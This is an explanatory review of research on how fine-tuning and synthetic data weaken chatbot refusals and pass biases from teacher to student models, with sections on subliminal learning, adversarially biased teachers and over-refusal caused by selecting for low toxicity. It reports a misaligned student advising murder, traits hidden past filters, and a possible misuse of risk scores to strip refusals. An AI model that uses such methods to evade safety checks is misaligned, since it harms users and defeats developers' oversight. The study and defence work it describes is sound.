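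The difference appeared at the last token before the model's answer, where the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in models with weakened refusals, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a model's compliance had risen, the closer its representations of harmful requests had moved to those of harmless ones. This is good evidence that fine-tuning breaks the link between detecting harm and refusing, rather than erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

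It is less clear where in the model the link breaks. Guo and colleagues attribute the break to the final layers, partly because copying the final layer's activity from the safe version into the damaged one restored 97% of the preference for refusing. That result is nearly guaranteed, because a model computes its next token directly from the final layer's activity. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues studied, the change was already visible halfway through the layers.

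A third line of research tracks how a model's weights change during training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model on harmful replies and recorded how its weights changed, which gave them a "danger direction". They found a "safety direction" in the same way, using preference data that favoured safe replies. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in each direction.

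The weights of Qwen3 8B drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Refusals seem to survive a certain amount of change in the weights before they collapse, so a developer who tests after a small update could get a reassuring result shortly before the collapse. More data made the drift larger. The final safety score was 3.8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 with 50,000.

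The name "danger direction" may overstate what the researchers measured. They found this direction with supervised fine-tuning, which they also used on the ordinary data, but found the safety direction with DPO. Some of the movement shared by fine-tuning on ordinary data and the danger direction might therefore come from learning to imitate answers. Still, moving the weights further in the danger direction without any training made the model less safe, so the direction does affect behaviour.

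*Beyond Safe Data* describes a related theory, that fine-tuned models revert towards what they learned in pretraining. The results for Gemma 2B don't fit this theory well, because the model's toxicity rose far above its base rate. Drift and the first-token explanation are compatible, since a small change in the weights could alter how a reply begins.

### Replaying safety examples

If later training overwrites refusals, one remedy is to mix some of the original safety data into the new training data. Most developers don't publish their safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has each model generate a substitute. The model writes safety-related requests and answers them. A program removes requests that are garbled, repetitive or off topic, and a guard model checks for unsafe answers, which the pipeline rewrites as safe ones. The resulting examples make up 10% of the later training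 data.

Fang and colleagues tried this with four chat models and five ordinary tasks, including mathematics and medical exam questions. They compared it with adding no safety data and with adding either of two public safety datasets. Only OLMo 2's developers had published their model's original safety data. The table shows the average share of replies that a guard model flagged as harmful after training.

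| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| Self-generated | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

The self-generated examples worked about as well as OLMo 2's original data and lowered the rate of harmful replies for every model. BeaverTails, a public collection with human safety labels, made three of the four models much less safe, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. BeaverTails also includes unsafe replies, so a developer has to filter it carefully before training a model to imitate it. Wang and colleagues used these unsafe replies to find one of their danger directions.

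Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from rewriting the unsafe answers. With the model's raw answers, the harmful rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no safety data. Deleting the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and rewriting them lowered it to 0.58%. The method therefore reinforces a model's earlier training and also teaches it to refuse requests it used to answer unsafely. Some of the models were safer after the update than before it.

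More safety data was not always better. When safety data rose from 10% to 30% of the data for a mathematics task, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses to one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too many generated examples add noise, but they did not test this. The method reduced task accuracy by at most about two points for three of the models, but Mistral lost nine points on a pronoun test and four on medical questions.

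These results cover harmful replies and task accuracy but not needless refusals. Guard models helped correct the training examples and grade the results, so their systematic errors could affect both.

A developer can also restore a model's safety after fine-tuning has weakened it. After an update on 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues brought the rate of harmful responses back to 0% with 10 safety examples. After an update on 5,000, they needed 50. General test scores mostly stayed stable, though one fell by more than ten points in one version. The repaired model also needs testing for needless refusals.

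### Scoring training examples for risk

Instead of adding safety examples, a developer can try to remove the ordinary examples that do the most damage. A toxicity classifier won't find them, because they contain nothing toxic. Wang and colleagues used their two directions to give each example a risk score. They calculated how one training step on the example would change the weights, then compared that change with each direction:

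risk = movement in the danger direction − movement in the safety direction

They calculated this separately for each part of the model that LoRA adjusts and added up the results. They also scaled every change to the same size, because examples with short replies otherwise tended to score high whether or not they were risky.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly, took 1,000 from each of five risk levels and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3 8B on each set. From the riskiest set to the safest, the models gave harmful replies to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of the test requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates ranged from 79.8% to 4.7%. Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the rate of harmful replies fell at every step in 10 of 12 tests. Scores from Qwen3 8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the rate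 fell from 28.9% to 2.0%, so a developer could score the data with a smaller model.

These results look much better than those Guo and colleagues got by choosing low-conflict examples, but Wang and colleagues used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues adjusted all the weights. Choosing low-risk examples probably helps most when the training changes the model only slightly.

Filtering out the riskiest examples can also be impractical, because the developer may need them. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats damaged safety the most, but a restaurant's chatbot may need to learn from menus, which are lists. Format is also an unreliable guide to risk, since mathematics problems left most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested almost unchanged. For role-play data, *Beware of Your Po!* proposes scoring each example for both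 role-play value and safety, so that a developer can weigh one against the other.

Someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could also misuse risk scores by picking the highest-scoring examples to train on. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would see only ordinary text.

### Re-testing after every update

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace a new safety test. Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing before and after fine-tuning, and report that none of the uploaded models they examined came with safety results. The restaurant should keep its replies from versions A and B so it can calculate the share retained each time it updates the chatbot.

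A test of whether safety gains survive later fine-tuning should measure refusals and toxicity separately. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Dolly, then scored the toxicity of their replies to requests for hate speech, counting only the replies that complied. Mistral's replies became more toxic on average after fine-tuning, and some were extremely toxic. Llama complied with more harmful requests than before, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less, so a toxicity score alone could have missed much of the damage. The test should also include jailbreaks, because most of the damage from synthetic data in Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment did not show up with plain requests.

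Safety results can vary between training runs because chance affects which examples the model sees first and how it starts learning. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, one resulting Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. In Cao and colleagues' study, the median gap between runs that differed only in their seed was 5 points, and the largest was 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs counted as having weakened refusals and others did not. A developer who retrains with the same data and settings therefore still has to test the new version before customers use it.

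## How the generator's biases reach the student model

Testing a chatbot after every update can reveal a change in its behavior but not the cause, which may be the generator if the new training data is synthetic. A student model imitates the generator's visible output, including its stereotypes, long-windedness and tendency to refuse. If someone has tampered with the generator to bias it, the student may pick up that bias too. In some experiments, students have acquired a generator's traits from data in which neither people nor classifiers could detect them.

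### Length, toxicity and bias after training on a teacher's answers

In *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues found that training on a teacher's answers changes student models but doesn't simply turn them into copies of the teacher. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, which are ordinary instructions not meant to bring out bias or abuse. They then used each set of answers to train three students, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

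Reply length changed the most. Mixtral's replies became more than twice as long after it trained on Llama 2 7B's answers, and so did Llama 2 7B's after it trained on Mixtral's. Students that trained on their own answers wrote slightly shorter replies than before. The variety of words changed by up to 16%. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students, with the largest rise, 40%, in Mixtral trained on Llama 2 7B's answers.

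Llama 2 13B became more biased about disability after training on the 7B model's answers, with its score on one bias test rising from 7.71% to 13.88%. But some students became less biased even though their teacher was more biased than they were. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that the rise in toxicity may also have a cause other than the teachers, because the students may have lost some of the effect of their safety training. That would fit Cao and colleagues' finding that Alpaca data weakened refusals in every run. Testing a student before and after training therefore can't show how much of a change came from the teacher.

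The students' judgement changed too. When Mixtral chose the better of two answers, it agreed with people 67% of the time before training on Llama 2 7B's answers and 57% afterwards. A developer who uses a student as a critic in the next round of generation could get worse screening as well as different prose.

### Choosing what the student inherits

A developer can also use inheritance deliberately. Shimabucoro and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B, scored them for one property, and trained the student only on the answer with the best score. They called this active inheritance and compared it with training on an answer picked at random from the ten. The method works for properties that ordinary training can't optimise directly, such as word count, because the developer only has to measure the property, not calculate how each weight affects it.

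| Student and property | Before training | Random answers | Chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, length in tokens | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Mixtral, length in tokens | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Llama 2 7B, variety of words | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Mixtral, variety of words | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral, toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

The toxicity figures are worst-case scores, from 0 to 100, for replies to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so the high numbers don't mean that most replies were toxic.

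How the training answers were selected had a large effect on toxicity. Training on random answers made Mixtral slightly more toxic, while training on the least toxic ones lowered its toxicity score by a third. Most of the change in Mixtral's reply length came from training on Llama 2's answers, rather than from selecting among them. With random answers, its replies grew to an average of 290 tokens, well above Llama 2's own average of 196 before training.

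Selecting training data for one property can also select for others. In one published example, a model continued a prompt about American politics with a rant that scored 0.43 for toxicity. After training on the least toxic answers, it refused, saying it could not provide responses containing profanity or insults, and this reply scored 0.11. Refusing is an easy way to get a low toxicity score. Shimabucoro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not monitor such side effects. A restaurant that chose its training replies this way might get a chatbot that lectures angry customers about their language instead of finding their orders, so it should also score replies for usefulness.

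### Caricatured customers

In role-play generation, the model also has to imitate kinds of people, and it may exaggerate them. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) measured how often simulated people were caricatures, using two criteria. *Shachi* (2025), a later simulation framework that reproduced the test, describes these as an individuation score, which tells whether a simulated persona can be distinguished from a default one, and an exaggeration score, which measures how far the simulation amplifies features associated with the persona and topic. A persona can therefore differ from the default without being a caricature.

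GPT-4's simulations were especially prone to caricature when they portrayed political or marginalised groups, and also when the topic was general and uncontroversial. Simulated customer service conversations may therefore be prone to it too, since most are about ordinary problems such as a cold pizza. With no controversy to respond to, a model asked to play a Muslim customer may bring religion into the complaint only because the description mentions it.

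Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the student to write only the chatbot's replies, not the customer's stereotyped messages, but the replies can be biased too. If the generator's chatbot explains the menu more slowly to customers described as immigrants, the student could learn to do the same. The size of this effect is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues measured the simulations, not students trained on them. Newer generators may also caricature less than GPT-4 did in 2023.

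The usual checks on role-play data won't catch a caricature. It never contradicts its description, so a faithfulness critic will pass it, and it may contain no toxic language. A better check is to generate the conversation many times with the same complaint, changing only the customer's group. If the chatbot apologises to one group and asks another for proof of purchase, the developer has found a bias that no single conversation would reveal.

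### When models train on models' output

Visible habits can build up if each new model trains on text from the previous one. Rare kinds of text become rarer and eventually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Shimabucoro and colleagues review several earlier studies that found this loss, along with worse performance and less diverse output.

Chance alone can cause some of the loss. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a hint of self-harm, a sample of 2,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of containing none (0.999^2000). A model trained only on a sample with none would never produce such a conversation, and neither would later models trained on its output.

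Rare cases disappear faster when generators overproduce typical text. Suppose 4% of a restaurant's real conversations involve an allergic reaction, and each generator produces such conversations half as often as they occur in its training data. If each new model trains only on the previous one's output, the share falls to 2% after one round and to 0.125%, or 1 conversation in 800, after five.

Now suppose that a fifth of the data in each round is fresh human dialogue, in which the share is still 4%. If p is the share of allergy scenes in the training data, the decline stops when

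p = 0.8 × p/2 + 0.2 × 4%

which gives a p of about 1.3%. With half the data from people, it would settle at about 2.7%. Fresh human data therefore sets a floor under the loss but doesn't restore the original share, so a developer who cares about allergies should also add such scenes on purpose. The human data has to be human, too. Contractors who secretly paste in a chatbot's answers would lower the floor.

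Real systems should collapse more slowly than this example, because developers usually start each round from a model already pretrained on a lot of human text. Many also generate data only once, from a fixed teacher. The restaurant would be at greater risk of collapse if it trained each year's chatbot on last year's chat logs. The customers' messages would be new human text every year, but a model would have written all the replies, so the replies would become less varied.

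### Biased and misaligned teachers

Someone may also deliberately give a generator a bias. Two studies measured how much of this kind of bias reaches the student.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested student models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. The test questions don't give enough information to determine, for example, who committed a crime, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is a model's tendency to choose the stereotyped answer multiplied by the percentage of questions it gets wrong. A model with a tendency of 0.5 that got 40% of the questions wrong would score 20.

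The table shows the change in Llama 3.1 8B's score, averaged over four stereotypes, after training on a teacher's code or creative writing. The researchers had filtered out every text that mentioned the stereotyped group.

| Teacher | Code, 3 passes | Code, 6 passes | Creative writing, 3 passes | Creative writing, 6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.9 | −6.9 | −3.4 | −6.4 |
| Misaligned | +13.2 | +4.5 | +21.6 | +22.0 |

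Data from the ordinary teacher reduced bias in all four tests, while data from the misaligned teacher increased it. But developers shouldn't count on the reduction, because creative writing from an ordinary teacher barely changed the bias score (+0.9) in a separate control. Data from a misaligned teacher that had not been given a particular bias raised the score by only 4.7 points, and the increase was not concentrated on one group.

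Transfer was stronger within a model family. Mistral 7B's score rose by 19.3 points after training on data from a Mistral teacher, but by 6.6 with data from a Llama teacher. For OLMo 2 7B, data from its own family raised the score by 13.5 points, while Llama's data lowered it by 2.7. Transfer was also weak for mathematics data, which never raised the score by more than 2.5 points, perhaps because there is little freedom in how to write a correct solution. Role-play dialogue leaves as much freedom as creative writing, so it may transfer bias to a similar degree. Cho and colleagues did not test role-play dialogue or preference training, only supervised fine-tuning on other kinds of data.

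A student can end up more biased than its teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studied biases such as inserting advertisements into answers. When the bias was limited to one task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. When it was meant to spread widely, the student showed it roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks not in its training data.

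Such ratios can overstate the problem when the starting rate is low, since a rise from 0.5% to 14.5% is also 29-fold. But they do show that testing the generator is not enough, because a bias too rare to notice there may be common in the student.

### The owl experiment and its controls

Subliminal learning does not require an attacker. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, they instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers in a strict format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, which had not received the instruction, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

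The students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite mentioned it 12% of the time. Training on thousands of number lists could by itself change how a model talks about animals, but this control group had that training too, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

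Another possible explanation is that the filter missed something, such as a number with a cultural link to owls. The researchers read many examples and had language models look for the trait, but neither method found it reliably. Testing different students gave better evidence against this explanation. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen 2.5 student. If the lists had contained a general reference to owls, Qwen should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, which the researchers attribute to a shared starting point in training.

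The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems, which are closer to real training data than lists of numbers. The most worrying test for safety used a misaligned teacher, which the researchers had trained on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and in the mathematics version kept only solutions with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students of this teacher still gave harmful replies, while students of ordinary teachers did not. When a user who was tired of her husband asked what to do, one student advised her to murder him in his sleep.

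A few shocking replies don't show how often a student misbehaves. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, describe the misalignment in such experiments as statistically significant but modest, and as a general worsening of behaviour without any specific aim. Cloud and colleagues call the traits they tested simplistic. In a follow-up, *Beyond Owls* (2026), a team that included three of them trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. Students trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%, so the effect extends beyond favourite animals.

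### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough step towards imitating the teacher does not move the student away from the teacher. This holds for any input, even one unrelated to the teacher's trait.

The simplest case shows why. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights from the shared starting point by a small amount d, a list with one number for each weight. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student tries to reduce the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by d, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the two point the same way:

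d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. The square is zero only if the change to the teacher had no effect on its outputs for that input.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the teacher has moved by (3, 4). If the number task depends only on the first weight, the student's step is proportional to (3, 0). The dot product of (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 3 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 9, which is positive, so the student has moved partly towards the teacher.

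The student may not acquire everything the teacher does. Suppose some behaviour is measured by twice the second weight minus the first. The teacher's change raises it by 5, but a student step of (3, 0) lowers it by 3. The guarantee covers the direction in the weights and the objective that the teacher's own step was reducing, since d then points in the direction that reduces that objective fastest. If one small step of training increased the teacher's preference for owls, imitating the teacher won't reduce the student's, but other behaviours could change in either direction.

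Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps that aren't especially small, so the theorem explains why transfer is possible but not how large it will be. It also doesn't apply directly to the owl teacher, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. A test outside language does support the general idea. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned to recognise them from the teacher's other outputs, without seeing any digits or the teacher's answers about them.

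### The dispute over LoRA

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues challenged the importance of the effect. They mainly used Qwen 2.5 7B, with 10,000 number lists per animal, and varied LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights it adds to the model. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

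Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. In one test, the student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time when the prompt called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular settings and an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

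They could not check whether this applies to the original GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues in November with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They reproduced the rise and fall in transfer with rank, but pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng's group tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most and transfer declined steadily as rank increased. This held for all four animals they tried, including dolphins.

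The amount of data explained much of the remaining variation in transfer. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model biased toward cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every adapter rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect, so the student needs new examples, not just more training.

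Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student can't memorise thousands of separate lists, so it reproduces them more simply by becoming more like the teacher. In support of this, they found that penalising large changes to the weights also increased transfer at high ranks. The link with rank may differ for other kinds of data. In Feng's earlier forum post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, transfer increased with rank when the student learned from preference data, whereas in the later paper it mostly stayed flat or fell.

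Other experiments also indicate that LoRA is not essential. When Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher a stronger bias than an instruction can, the bias transferred even with full fine-tuning, and it transferred to Llama and Phi models for which the original method had failed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 number lists to train students that handle both text and images. The log-probability of answers showing the teacher's trait rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, making those answers typically about 48 and 31 times as probable. After full fine-tuning, students of a cat-loving teacher also drew cats more often.

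Subliminal learning can happen without LoRA, but part of the original challenge stands. Everyone who tried full fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of lists from a teacher that was only told to love an animal found little or no transfer. Feng and colleagues also reported each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their results show how much transfer is possible, not how much a developer's usual settings would produce. They tested their students under the same system prompt as in training, so their results don't contradict the finding about matching prompts.

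These findings offer little reassurance to developers of small chatbots, who often use LoRA and usually keep the same system prompt in training and in use. LoRA helped preserve safety training in Guo and colleagues' experiments by slowing the loss of refusals, but it may also make hidden traits easier for the model to pick up.

### From number lists to dialogue

Dialogue is much richer than lists of numbers, and a trait can leave faint traces in it. In an experiment called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. A filter and a language model then remove every answer that seems to refer to it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, including some from a different model family. Later studies found that people and language models could often spot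 subtle signs of the preference in the remaining text. The seemingly hidden signal in dialogue may therefore be ordinary content that the first filter missed but a second reader could find.

Human-written data can also pass on a model's biases if a model selects it. Feng and colleagues had a model that favoured owls score existing pairs of responses, including human-written posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and trained students on the pairs with high scores. In some of these tests, the students came to favour owls. A developer who uses a language model to pick the best human conversations should treat that model as a possible source of bias, just like a generator.

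The riskiest way to produce safety data is probably to fine-tune a generator on harmful text, have it write the chatbot's replies as well as the customers' messages, and train a student that starts from the same base model. A developer might do this for good reasons, since the fine-tuning, as in *ToxiLab*, is meant to make the generator write abuse. But the set-up resembles the misaligned-teacher experiment. Using the altered model only for the customers, and an unaltered one for the replies, would avoid training the student to imitate the altered model. Taking the altered model from a different family than the student would reduce the risk further.

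### Auditing a student for inherited bias

Because the training examples may look harmless, an audit has to test the models themselves. The developer should give the same bias tests to the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. The student should then train again from its original weights, once on dialogue from a teacher in another family and once on human dialogue, with the same number of examples, situations and settings. Suppose the tests produced these results:

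| Model | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 30% |
| Student before training | 10% |
| Student trained on the teacher's dialogue | 18% |
| Student trained on dialogue from another family's teacher | 11% |
| Student trained on human dialogue | 14% |

The student's rate rose by 8 points with the first teacher and by only 1 point with the second, so most of the increase probably came from the first teacher's data and not from fine-tuning in general. If both synthetic datasets had raised the rate to 18%, the shared situations or training settings would be more likely causes. With 1,000 questions per model, the difference between 18% and 11% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a much smaller test could miss it.

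Training another student, from an unrelated model family, on the first teacher's dialogue can help locate the bias. If that student also becomes more biased, the cause is probably something in the text that a careful reader could find. If only a student from the teacher's own family does, a hidden pattern is more likely, and deleting suspicious examples may not help.

Multiple-choice questions alone are not enough to audit a student model for biases inherited from its teacher. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests. In one run described in the forum post, the probability of the answer "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps before the student began to say it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a teacher is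 biased by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, the student always learns that pattern, even if its behaviour shows no sign of the trait. An audit should therefore include open-ended conversations and, where the developer has access to the model, the probabilities of biased answers.

For the restaurant, that would mean sending the same complaint under different names, ages and backgrounds, and comparing refunds, refusals, tone and length. The tester should use the system prompt that customers will get, since a different one could hide the effect, and the judge should be unrelated to the teacher. Generating the training data more than once would also help, because in Nief and colleagues' experiments the random seed used to generate the data affected the result much more than the training seed.

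The human dialogue used for comparison in this audit is also biased, because contractors have stereotypes and labels depend partly on which groups the labellers come from. In the example, training on the teacher's dialogue produced 4 points more bias than training on the human dialogue. But a synthetic dataset that only matched the human one would still raise the chatbot's bias from 10% to 14%.

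## Dividing a budget between people and models

Audits, like writing or labelling dialogue, take people's time, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which jobs most need a person. A synthetic example can cost less than a hundredth as much as a human one, but most comparisons of the two kinds of data ignore this and use the same number of examples of each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount of money on each.

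### What $1,000 buys

The researchers trained three open base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to hold helpful conversations and to summarize Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO, using LoRA in both stages. The human preference data came from existing collections. For the synthetic conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model played both a randomly chosen persona and an assistant, and wrote two versions of the last reply. Qwen3 32B compared the two versions 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label.

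Banerjee and colleagues estimate the price of a human example at $1.30, based on safety data from an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to provoke chatbots. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. At these prices, $1,000 buys about 769 human examples or 98,000 synthetic helpfulness conversations.

Nearly all the money spent on synthetic data went to judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, while judging them cost $1,053. With one verdict per pair instead of 32, the total price would fall to about $0.0005 per pair, though the labels would be noisier. These prices exclude training, which costs more with 98,000 examples than with 769.

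### Early and late gains

Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with reference responses to 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's response. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000 for both kinds of data, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 examples.

Most of the gain in helpfulness from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gain levelled off. Spending more could also do harm. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers suggest that data from a single small generator and a single judge soon contained little new for the model to learn.

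Training on $1,000 of HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness collections, barely improved the models. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. That budget is 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data, recovered to 42% with $7,800, and reached only 53% with $15,600.

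Quantity alone does not explain synthetic data's advantage on summaries. The first $100 paid for about 5,200 synthetic examples and produced most of the improvement, while with 10,000 human examples every model did worse than its best result with synthetic data. However, it is less clear that people would agree with the judge on this task. When two of the researchers rated the same 50 comparisons, they agreed with each other on 80% for helpfulness but only 60% for summaries.

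Human data also varied widely in quality. Preferences in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) come from Reddit scores, with a comment treated as better than an earlier one on the same post if it scored higher. Training on SHP lowered every model's win rate. Jokes and highly visible comments tend to score well on Reddit, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums and to pairs with large score differences didn't fix the problem. Developers should therefore test a small batch of human data first, whether they pay for it or download it free.

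### Splitting the money

If a developer spends a share α of the budget on people and the rest on synthetic data, then

human examples / synthetic examples = α / (1 − α) × synthetic price / human price

Banerjee and colleagues round the price ratio for helpfulness to 1/130. Even if 90% of the money goes to people, the ratio of human to synthetic conversations is 9 × 1/130, or about 1/14. Out of $13,000, $11,700 buys 9,000 human conversations, and the remaining $1,300 buys about 127,000 synthetic ones. To get equal numbers, the developer would have to spend more than 99% of the money on people.

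The researchers tested splits from 95/5 to 99/1 at $13,000. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and some did worse than both. Llama's summaries, for example, won 52% to 56% of comparisons. The researchers advise developers to use only one source, but their results don't rule out more selective mixing, because all the mixtures had the same total budget and nobody chose the human examples to fill gaps in the synthetic ones. The researchers suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data.

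Some evidence suggests that small amounts of human data can help. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) kept the training set at 5,000 examples for most of its fact-checking and question-answering tasks and varied how many were synthetic. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the models over purely synthetic training. At $1.30 each, those 125 human examples would cost about $163. In the mathematical model in *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), the best use of a fixed budget also combines human preference labels with cheaper machine labels. Neither result is about safety, and a chatbot's replies are harder to score than factual answers.

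### What may carry over to safety

Banerjee and colleagues measured neither toxicity nor refusals. They told the judge that a good response avoids harmful or inappropriate language, but the test prompts came from a helpfulness collection and weren't designed to provoke harmful responses. A model could have a high win rate on these prompts and still respond harmfully to others, for example by giving a customer the delivery driver's home address.

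The price gap probably carries over to safety data, because the human price comes from attacks on chatbots. The early levelling-off may carry over too, since Minder and colleagues found something similar with safety examples, where going beyond 5% of the dialogue data added little protection against jailbreaks. Human data is much less certain to eventually overtake synthetic data on safety. That could depend on how well the generator writes hostile customers, which an 8-billion-parameter model may do badly. A stronger generator could reach a higher peak, but its output would cost more.

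Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, though with classifiers instead of chatbots. They trained small models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 for $28. Classifiers trained on the larger machine-labelled set did better on a human-labelled test set than those trained on the human labels. A yes-or-no label from a person cost about 8 cents, far less than a $1.30 conversation, but a machine label was still about 77 times cheaper.

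### Sending hard cases to people

Human labels should be most useful where a model's labels are likely to be wrong. Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a model to predict which preference pairs would benefit most from a human label, and found that these included pairs whose prompts raised a moderate safety concern. This makes sense because a request for a bomb recipe is easy to judge, while a question about a colleague's medication could be innocent or harmful.

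Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find the hard cases:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The reward model scores both responses in each pair, and a program ranks the pairs by how far the supposedly better response is ahead.
3. Pairs with a large lead keep their labels. Where the supposedly better response is far behind, the label is probably wrong, so the program reverses it.
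4. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the most trustworthy machine labels, and the process repeats.

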